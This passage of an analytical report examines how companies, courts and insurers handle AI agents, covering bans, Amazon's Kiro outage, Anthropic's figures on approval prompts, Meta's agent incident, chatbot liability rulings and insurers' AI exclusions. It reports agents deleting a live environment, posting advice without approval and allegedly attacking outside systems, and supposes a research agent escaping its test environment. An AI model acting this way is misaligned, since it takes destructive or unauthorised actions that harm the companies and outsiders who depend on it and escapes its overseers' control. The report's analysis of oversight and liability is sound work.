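The bans seem to have lasted as a general policy at least until late September, when *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026), a post on the project's own blog, reported that most organisations' IT departments still banned agents like OpenClaw by default and that companies had deployed few always-running agents of this kind. Lin was announcing a version designed to overcome those bans, so he had a reason to stress them, and he gave no count. But the claim is also unflattering to the project, which makes it somewhat more credible. It doesn't settle whether any particular ban, such as Kakao's, is still in force.

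Demand for such agents continued, and by March other companies were competing to offer versions that a security department might accept. Nvidia released a set of services called NemoClaw to make OpenClaw more secure, and Perplexity pitched its own agent as the safer alternative. When Anthropic let users start tasks on their computers from a phone, one entrepreneur, quoted by Axios, called it "OpenClaw for grown-ups". Lin's enterprise version adds separate compartments for trusted and untrusted work, finer permissions and an audit trail. Red Hat and OpenAI were piloting it in September.

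Meta's staff also had an alternative, an in-house agent called MyClaw that had access to their work files and chat logs, according to The Next Web (2026). If Meta did ban OpenClaw, it banned an outside product while giving its own similar agent a good deal of access.

Under the decision rule, a company loses little by banning an unknown tool. Nobody has measured p, the yearly chance of a harmful act, and the company forgoes the tool's benefit only until a safer product arrives. Security departments can keep such a ban in place for months. Once a version with tolerable controls is available, the benefit is the same and the estimated risk is lower, so most of the reason for the ban is gone.

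### Kiro and the December interruption

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS had suffered at least two outages involving its own AI tools. The main one, in mid-December 2025, lasted 13 hours. Citing four unnamed people, the newspaper said engineers had let Kiro fix a problem by itself, and the agent had decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of the four calling the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agents had the same permissions as a human operator and nobody had to review their changes.

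Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said someone had given too much access to a role, the bundle of permissions attached to an account, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a command typed by hand. According to Amazon, the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". In an earlier statement reported by The Decoder, it had made the narrower claim that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service".

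Apart from the second outage, the two sides disagree more about how to describe what happened than about the facts. In its reply, Amazon calls the interruption brief without saying how long it lasted, and does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon is right that an agent without the permission could not have done this, and that a careless engineer with the same role could have. But an engineer asked to repair a live service would usually hesitate before deleting it, and the people who gave Kiro an operator's access were relying on it to show similar judgement. An agent's permissions largely determine how much autonomy it has, so "misconfigured access" and "too much autonomy" can describe the same mistake.

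Amazon told reporters it had seen no evidence that agents make such errors more often than people do, but its published reply contains no error rates, so it can't be used to compare the two per change.

After the Kiro outage, Amazon introduced several safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". This could mean that a colleague must approve each change, or only who gets access. Either way, an engineer can no longer give an agent unrestricted access to production without a colleague's approval. Amazon did this after an interruption it considered trivial, which suggests that a well-run company will tighten production access without waiting for a lawsuit or a large loss. Replit's first step was also to restrict its agent's access to live databases.

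### The disputed sign-off rule

Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March, one of which kept customers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. The Financial Times, citing internal documents, wrote that a briefing for the weekly technology meeting had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, and that someone had then deleted the reference.

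It also obtained an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the site's technology. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Fortune described the rule as one of several guardrails that Amazon would use the meeting to implement.

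Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It also said that the outages were unrelated, that none involved code written by AI, and that only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Corey Quinn (2026), who writes a newsletter about AWS, criticized the company's second public correction of the Financial Times in three weeks. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, he wrote that Amazon's communications had moved from "informing" to "coping".

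Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, or the rule may have applied to only some teams. Amazon has confirmed only one of the two requirements, the peer review announced in February. A senior sign-off rule would have been the more interesting of the two because it would have singled out AI-assisted work for extra checking. It would also have taken up the time of the company's most expensive engineers, and more of it as the agents got faster.

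### What happens to approval prompts

The person using an agent often decides how closely to supervise it, within the permissions the security department allows. The most detailed figures on supervision come from Anthropic, which can see how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. It published them in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

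| Measure | Sample and method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | All interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025 | About 20% for users with under 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Permission prompts approved | Claude Code users; no sample size published | 97% |
| Plans rejected when the agent proposes one | Claude Code users; no sample size published | 39% |
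| Sessions that start with permission checks bypassed | Interactive sessions, mid-2026 | 25% |
| Dangerous commands refused by a person | 1,053 paid testers, one planted command each | 13.6% |
| Agent actions with at least one apparent safeguard | 998,481 random actions by customers' own agents, classified by Claude | 80% |

The rise from 20% to over 40% compares newer users with more experienced ones. Some of the difference may come from cautious people giving up on the agent early, so it probably overstates how much individual users relax. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so these users had chosen to turn the prompts off.

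Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping) compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is partly convincing, but the most common reasons for interrupting had little to do with preventing damage. In 32% of cases users were supplying missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also prevents damage only if it happens in time, and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds.

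Most commands are harmless and should be approved, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93%, but without sample sizes the two figures can't establish a trend. The experiment is better evidence of carelessness. Anthropic hired professional testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through, it changed the text of one approval prompt to a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

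The testers had no stake in the code, so people guarding their own company's data might do better. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automatic check called auto mode that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even if real engineers rejected dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

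These numbers change the calculation for the hypothetical company that refused to let an agent release code. The permission would have brought $50,000 a year in benefits, against $15,000 in other costs and a 1% yearly chance of a $4 million loss, which is an expected loss of $40,000. If prompts stop 13.6% of harmful acts, the expected loss falls to $34,560, and the permission is worth $440 a year before counting the time people spend clicking. If a check stops 89%, the expected loss falls to $4,400, and the benefit exceeds the costs by enough that the company readily grants the permission. Because a better safeguard makes each action safer, it also leads the company to delegate more.

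Anthropic made a similar choice for its customers. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans used auto mode by default. Large organisations had to opt in at first, to give their administrators time to review the change, and an administrator can still switch the mode off for everyone. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks altogether.

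The figures on customers' own agents are better evidence of what companies do. In that sample, 80% of actions had some safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are less reassuring about the typical company than about the typical action, because the sample covers one supplier's customers, nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and a long coding job counts many times. Claude judged the safeguards from the text around each action, so it could have missed a later review. An action also needed only one safeguard to be counted, so the 80% might well have included actions like those of PocketOS's agent, which was working in a test environment under written rules.

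### Advice, in-house agents and the limits of access rules

Access rules do little when an agent gives bad advice to somebody who has the access it lacks. This happened at Meta in March, when an engineer used an in-house agent similar to OpenClaw to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw the incident report. The colleague followed the advice, and for almost two hours company and user data was open to engineers who were not authorised to see it. Meta confirmed the incident, which it rated at its second-highest severity level, but said that nobody had mishandled user data. An employee told The Information that other security problems had made matters worse.

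The agent at Meta only wrote a forum post. A person with legitimate permissions acted on its advice, as also happened in the retail incident that Amazon attributed to an outdated wiki. Narrower permissions for the agent would have stopped the Meta post but not the Amazon mistake, because Amazon's tool was meant to give advice. A second reviewer might have caught either mistake by checking the facts as well as the commands.

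The strictness of a security policy also depends on who writes it, and AI developers write policies for tools they build themselves. OpenAI began the work that became OpenClaw's enterprise version, then donated it to the foundation that runs the project. By September, while most IT departments were still refusing to allow the original version, OpenAI was running OpenClaw agents with full access to codebases. Lin quotes an OpenAI engineer praising an agent that can trace a vague complaint about glitchy streaming, write a fix, submit it with video evidence and merge it into the code. He didn't mention anyone approving the merge, though OpenAI may require it.

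## The Air Canada chatbot ruling and the law on harm done by agents

Lawyers who write a company's rules for agents have few court rulings to go on. The best known concerns Air Canada's chatbot and a payment of 812.02 Canadian dollars.

### The bereavement fare

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned incorrect information from the airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offered reduced fares after a death in the immediate family, and its chatbot wrongly told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could apply for one within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot's answer linked to a page explaining that the airline did not accept such requests after the trip.

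Moffatt bought full-fare tickets in both directions and applied for the discount on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides couldn't agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but gave no reason. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's description of the argument, though people often attribute it to the airline. The argument he recorded was broader, since it would also have excused the airline for what its human staff told customers.

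Rivers rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's answer. This reasoning required no theory of artificial intelligence. He then applied the ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada replied that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another, or have to check one against the other.

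He awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. (Two addition slips in the decision seem to have cost Moffatt $20. The fares he lists add up to $1,640.36, not $1,630.36, and the discounted outbound ticket to $464.23, not $474.23.)

The ruling is well known but carries limited legal weight. Small-claims decisions like this one do not bind other courts, and Air Canada, represented by an employee, provided no information about how its chatbot worked. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care but did not explain what reasonable care would have involved, so a company with good testing records might do better. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, and an airline that had produced them might have won on that point.

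The award is too small to change how an airline runs a chatbot. The effect of liability depends on how many misled customers bring a claim. If one in 50 does and wins, the company pays 2% of the losses it causes, so s in the decision rule is 0.02 even though every claimant is paid in full. The publicity may have mattered more to other companies than the award did.

Moffatt's legal theory also depends on someone relying on a false statement. An agent that deletes a database can cause harm without anyone relying on what it writes, so the people harmed would usually need a different legal claim.

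### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has written the broader principle into section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California tech legislation roundup*. The section bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Its definition of AI, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers machine-based systems with varying autonomy that infer from their input how to produce outputs. That easily includes an airline's chatbot and a coding agent.

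The bill, AB 316, addressed a defence with no known examples of success, as the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) acknowledges. That analysis gives Air Canada as an example of a company that had tried the defence, but wrongly credits the airline with Rivers's phrase. Another analysis for the California Legislature explains why the defence was still a worry. In tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful harm, courts look for a human act. A defendant can sometimes escape liability if the harm had an independent cause, and an agent that chose its own steps might look like one.

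The bill's opponents, the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that judges would read the ban so broadly that defendants could present no evidence about the AI at all, but they didn't defend the excuse itself. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025, and the final text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability, and the fault of others.

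A plaintiff therefore still has to prove carelessness and causation. If a rental firm sued PocketOS in California over the lost bookings, PocketOS could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted alone. But the firm would have to show that PocketOS had been careless, perhaps by leaving a powerful token in a file, and that this had caused the loss. PocketOS could argue that Railway was partly to blame because it deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

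A defendant can also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which comes close to the forbidden defence. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, think this argument should fail. Courts look at whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened, and published accidents have already shown deployers that agents exceed their instructions and take irreversible actions. If courts accept this, each public account of an agent deleting a database makes it harder for the next company to claim that such harm was unforeseeable. The point about foreseeability is conventional, but the paper cites mainly Australian and English authorities and proposes a legal registry for agents, so it is not a neutral summary of Californian law.

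Under the negligence standard, s, the share of a loss that the firm bears, also depends on how careful the firm was. Roughly, a firm is careless if it omits a safeguard that costs less than the loss it would prevent on average. Suppose the hypothetical company from the decision rule could spend $5,000 a year on a restricted credential and halve its 1% risk of a $4 million loss. The credential would prevent $20,000 of expected loss a year, so a court could well find the company negligent if it didn't use one. But if the company had bought every worthwhile safeguard and the agent still caused the loss, a negligence claim would fail and s would be zero. Negligence law therefore gives firms a reason to improve their controls, but much less reason to limit what they delegate to agents once those controls are good.

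Strict liability would make the firm pay even when it had been careful. Blycha and colleagues call its use for AI agents an open legal question, and warn that it could stop companies from using agents at all unless there is a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

### When the vendor is responsible too

Air Canada and PocketOS were both deployers. *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case in California's federal courts, tests whether a software supplier can be liable as well. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected each time. He alleges that the tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer.

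Blycha and colleagues note that in July 2024 the judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of someone who acts for another under delegated authority. A company that takes on an employer's work of rejecting applicants, rather than just selling it spreadsheets, may be subject to the same discrimination law as the employer.

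At that stage of the case, the judge had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true and decide whether they would support a claim, so the order did not establish that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The agency theory came from the wording of employment discrimination laws, which already cover an employer's agents, so it may not extend to a coding tool that deletes files. If courts did apply it more widely, vendors would face more legal risk when selling more autonomous products, because a product that makes decisions looks more like a delegate than one that only displays information.

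### Agents on other companies' websites

In August 2026, a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled more favourably for a vendor in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). The case concerned Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

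Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that it would not allow this. Browsers normally send websites a line of text that identifies the software in use. Identifying the agent in that line would have let Amazon block it, and Perplexity chose not to do so. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent off the site while the case continued, but the appeals court put the order on hold.

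The Ninth Circuit overturned the order on 4 August. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the Assistant was a tool, not a person. The user accessed Amazon's computers with the tool's help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but its servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so on this evidence Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers. The judges added that the law is mainly a criminal statute, so they should resolve any ambiguity against liability. Amazon's reading might have made ordinary shoppers accomplices to a crime.

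Amazon's best precedent was a 2016 decision by the same court. That decision held a company called Power Ventures liable for causing messages to go out through Facebook, with users' permission, after Facebook had told it to stop. The judges distinguished the case partly because the earlier panel had assumed, without discussion, that Power Ventures gained access. They conceded that the earlier opinion implied this, so a later panel could reasonably decide the question differently.

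They also listed what they had not decided. Perplexity might still be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including under tort law. A vendor with more control over its agent might count as entering a site. Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with its customers.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to Yona, a legal writer at FindLaw. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that a software trade group backed the request, arguing that the ruling left unclear when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does. On 10 September, the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

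*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove this, it may matter a good deal, because the judges had limited their ruling to the facts before them.

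That weekend Amazon had also blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the stores Muse could visit. In a pop-up, Amazon told customers that access by an unauthorised agent broke the conditions of use they had accepted. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse could not see people's passwords. The block took effect within a day, while Amazon had been in court against Perplexity for ten months.

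The Ninth Circuit's reasoning is less comforting for companies that use agents than for vendors. If the user is the one who enters the site, then a firm that sends an agent to collect a supplier's prices is probably entering the site itself and bound by any terms it accepted. The judges did not decide whether that entry would be authorised. A careful lawyer would therefore want a list of the sites that the firm's agents may visit.

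### The European Union's product rules

In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people who had to prove fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. Without the directive, fault-based claims depend on the separate laws of the EU's 27 member states.

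The EU passed a new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, to replace rules from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove carelessness. Blycha and colleagues point out that courts judging whether a product is defective consider its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after sale. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

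These rights are strong, but few of the losses described so far would qualify. Under the directive, only individuals, not companies, can claim for their own losses. It covers death, injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes. Someone whose agent erased the family photographs might have a case. PocketOS's reservations and SaaStr's executive records were business data belonging to companies, so neither firm could use the directive. It also would not cover an overpaid airfare like Moffatt's, because that loss was purely financial.

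These rules also mostly don't cover an AI developer's internal use of its own models. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing on the market means first supplying a product in the EU for distribution or use there. A developer doesn't do that with a model it keeps to itself. But putting into service includes the first commercial use in the EU of a product that nobody had previously placed on the market. A developer that runs an unreleased research agent only in California does neither. One that lets staff in Dublin use the agent for commercial research might be putting it into service, but no court has yet had reason to decide this. Even then, a claimant would need to have suffered one of the covered kinds of personal loss.

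### How contracts pass the loss to the customer

Businesses that cannot rely on the directive must rely on their contracts, which the vendor usually writes. A typical software contract disclaims any promise that the product will work without errors, rules out claims for lost profits or data, and caps the vendor's liability for other losses. OpenAI's terms for individual users that took effect in December 2024 limited the company's liability to what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months or $100, whichever was greater. They also required any business using the service to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sued over that use. Large customers often negotiate better terms.

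Under such a cap, a customer who pays $200 a month and suffers a $4 million loss can recover at most $2,400, or 0.06% of the loss. Bearing the rest gives the customer a strong reason to restrict its agents, which supports the argument from corporate caution for deployers. But the cap gives vendors less reason to prevent losses, even though they choose many of the settings that matter. It can therefore leave the loss with the party that knows least about how to prevent it. Replit's customers, for example, could not see that their test and live apps shared a database, and Railway decided how much a token could do.

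Liability caps bind only the people who agreed to them. Someone outside the contract can still sue the vendor, but US courts generally reject negligence claims for financial losses without injury or property damage. A traveller stranded at a rental counter would normally have to claim against the rental firm, which would claim against PocketOS, which would claim against its suppliers. If each contract has its own cap, little of the traveller's loss may reach the company whose design choice caused it. Courts in many places refuse to enforce caps for deliberate wrongdoing, and some also refuse for gross negligence, but most agent accidents so far look like ordinary carelessness.

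### Firms that cannot pay

A court can't collect money that a company doesn't have, even if it removes a cap on liability or rejects the company's excuse. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a firm takes too little care and engages in too much risky activity when it could cause more harm than it can pay for, because the most it can lose is its assets.

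Suppose an agent has a 1% chance per year of causing $200 million of harm to outsiders, and a safeguard costing $500,000 a year would cut that chance to 0.1%. The safeguard would prevent $1.8 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. The table shows what firms of different sizes would do if the law made them pay for all the harm, up to the limit of their assets.

| Firm's assets | Expected payment without safeguard | Expected payment with safeguard | Yearly saving to the firm | Buys the safeguard? |
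|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 | No |
| $100 million | $1 million | $100,000 | $900,000 | Yes |
| $1 billion | $2 million | $200,000 | $1.8 million | Yes |

The firm starts to buy the safeguard once its assets exceed about $55.6 million. Shavell found that negligence law leads firms to take care at somewhat lower asset levels, because a firm that takes the required care isn't liable. In this example the threshold falls only slightly, to $50 million, and victims of a careful firm still receive no compensation under negligence law.

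Start-ups that build products on agents can easily resemble the $10 million firm. But even an AI developer worth $1 trillion would face only 5% of the loss from a $20 trillion disaster, the same share as the smallest firm in the table. Compulsory insurance would help if the insurer based each firm's premium on the danger its agents posed, but insurers have been adding exclusions for AI losses.

### Charging for near misses

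The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making AI developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues for punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have been far worse. The award would reflect the risk of disasters too large for anyone to compensate or insure. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

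Suppose the hypothetical company's agent, which had a 1% yearly chance of causing a $4 million loss, also had a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected catastrophic loss is $10 million a year. The smaller accident happens on average once in 100 years, so a court would have to add $1 billion to the damages each time to make the firm bear the full catastrophic risk. The firm's expected yearly cost would then rise from $55,000 to about $10.06 million, and it would refuse a permission worth $5 million a year. Without the added damages, it would have granted that permission even under full liability.

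Punitive damages work only if the firm can pay them. A firm worth $300 million would expect to lose at most $3 million a year, so it would still grant the permission. Weil therefore combines punitive damages with compulsory insurance.

The main objection is that nobody can measure the risk well enough. The award in this example depends on a 1 in 100,000 chance that no court could check, because the event has never happened. If one expert puts the chance ten times higher and another ten times lower, the award could be $10 billion or $100 million. A jury would have to choose between them after an accident, when the danger may look more obvious than it did beforehand. Weil's best answer is that ordinary damages already assume the catastrophic risk is zero, which is almost certainly too low. That is a good reason to want some charge, but it doesn't help a court decide how large the charge should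 be, and a badly wrong figure could stop useful work or hardly affect dangerous work.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be acceptable, and the award here would be 250 times the compensation. In 1993, though, the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. Weil's approach would work only if courts followed the 1993 reasoning or legislatures wrote a new rule.

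The proposal also works only if someone has suffered a loss they can sue over. California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026 after the company's agents allegedly attacked outside systems, shows that research agents can harm people outside the developer. But if a research agent escapes its test environment and staff stop it before it reaches anyone else's computers, no outsider can claim damages, so the developer pays nothing even though it risked a catastrophe.

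## Insurers' exclusions for AI losses and the cover that replaced them

An insurer that might have to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to prevent them, and it can act before anyone is harmed. It can charge more for a risky arrangement or set conditions, such as keeping backups where the agent can't delete them. It can inspect the customer's controls, usually through a questionnaire and occasionally by testing them. It can also turn the customer away or exclude such losses from the policy.

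Price, conditions and inspection work only if the insurer finds out what the agent is allowed to do. In the earlier hypothetical, letting the agent release code brings the company a benefit of $50,000 a year, with other costs of $15,000 and a 1% yearly chance of a $4 million loss. If insurance pays everything above the first $500,000, the company's own expected loss is $5,000 a year. The total cost to the company is then $20,000 a year, which is less than the benefit, so it lets the agent release code.

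A fair premium for the insurer's share of the risk would be $35,000 a year. If the insurer adds that amount when it learns of the permission, the cost rises to $55,000 and the company refuses the permission, as it would with no insurance. If the insurer never asks, the premium stays the same and the insurance has made the company less careful, which economists call moral hazard.

An exclusion also raises the cost to $55,000, but a company whose finance officer missed the new clause will keep acting as if the cost were $20,000.

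### From silent cover to exclusions

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so insurers paid for an AI loss if it met a policy's ordinary terms. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers had not priced the risk and seldom had a reason to ask about it, so silent cover did little to restrain anyone.

Insurers worry most about many customers having the same loss at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system that lets a whole production run of faulty goods through before anyone notices. In The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error.

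Losses that happen together are harder to insure than independent ones. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $4 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, totaling $400 million, and will almost never see more than 130. If every customer uses the same model and they all fail together, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of 10,000 claims, totaling $40 billion, and otherwise has none. The average yearly loss is the same, but premiums based on it would not keep the insurer solvent when the model failed. Real agents fall somewhere between these cases, since thousands of companies run them on a few models but give them different permissions.

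The American insurer W.R. Berkley had written the broadest AI exclusion by May 2025. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, published generative AI exclusions that insurers could use from January 2026. ISO wording underlies about 82% of US property and casualty policies, according to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*.

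On 23 November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude liabilities from AI tools such as chatbots and agents. PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* summarises the report. An executive at Mosaic, an insurer that had declined to cover the risks of large language models, called the models' outputs "too much of a black box". AIG told the newspaper that it had no plans to use its exclusions for the time being.

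### What the exclusions remove

A general liability policy pays when outsiders sue a business over injuries, damaged property, or "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and some copyright claims. The ISO exclusions modify this cover, while Berkley wrote its exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and the managers of employee benefit plans.

| Exclusion | Policy | Claims removed |
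|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability | Any claim based on, arising out of or attributable to anyone's use, deployment or development of AI |

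ISO defines generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and can create content or responses. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big “I”, reproduces the definition, which lists code among its examples and so easily covers a coding agent.

The phrase "arising out of" in an AI exclusion may matter more than the definition of AI. American courts often read the phrase to require only some causal connection, so AI need not be the main cause of the loss. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, describes a builder who uses AI only for one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the whole claim.

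Berkley's exclusion is much broader. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints the full text, which applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". One clause excludes claims over promises made by a chatbot, so an airline with this exclusion could not have claimed for the misleading answer Moffatt received. Another excludes claims over inadequate AI policies or training. Under this exclusion, a company that had controlled its agents carefully would get no more cover than a careless one. Berkley's definition of AI closely resembles the one in California's section 1714.46.

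Harrington (2026) points out in *AI Exclusions* that replacing "artificial intelligence" with "computers" in the same clause would make a policy nearly worthless. He expects insurers to use such exclusions mainly as a starting point, then offer limited cover for specified uses. Chubb already covers some AI losses but excludes incidents that cause widespread, simultaneous losses. QBE offers cover for fines under the EU's AI Act, up to 2.5% of the policy limit, or $250,000 on a $10 million policy.

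### Filed, approved and attached

An insurer files an exclusion with a state regulator, which approves it or lets it take effect. A customer loses cover only after an underwriter attaches the exclusion to their policy. Nearly all the published numbers are about filing and approval.

Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026. Of these, 2,369 (58%) were already in force, meaning that insurers could use them. The count doesn't measure how many customers had lost cover. There are also far fewer insurers than records, since an insurer that files one form in 40 states presumably creates 40 records.

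Estimates of how often regulators approve AI exclusions differ. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that regulators had approved about 41% of the AI exclusions in early-2026 data from Insuraviews, a firm that tracks filings, and rejected under 1%. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, citing The Information, puts the approval rate at over 80% for requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. Part of the gap is probably due to timing, because the Insuraviews data ran only to 21 April and would have included many undecided filings. When regulators refused an exclusion, they objected to overly broad language or a missing definition of generative AI.

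Much less is known about how often insurers attach these exclusions to policies. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them when he was interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer interviewed for the same article, expected rapid adoption but said insurers might hold back because customers may prefer a competitor without the exclusion. Insurers often file a form to have it available and apply it only to customers they consider risky.

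Underwriters have attached some AI exclusions. Haynes Boone's *Policyholder Playbook* quotes an actual policy that excludes claims "in any way involving" the customer's use of generative AI. The law firm adds that customers can negotiate such clauses. One policy doesn't show how common these exclusions are. The most confident forecast, that 95% of insurers would use the ISO exclusion forms immediately, came from a co-founder of Testudo, which sells replacement cover.

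AI exclusions may appear first in the policies that cover the largest losses. About 40% of the AI exclusions in the Insuraviews data were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a claim has used up the main policy. A company could therefore still be covered for a $1 million claim but not for most of a $20 million one.

### Specialist cover and its tests

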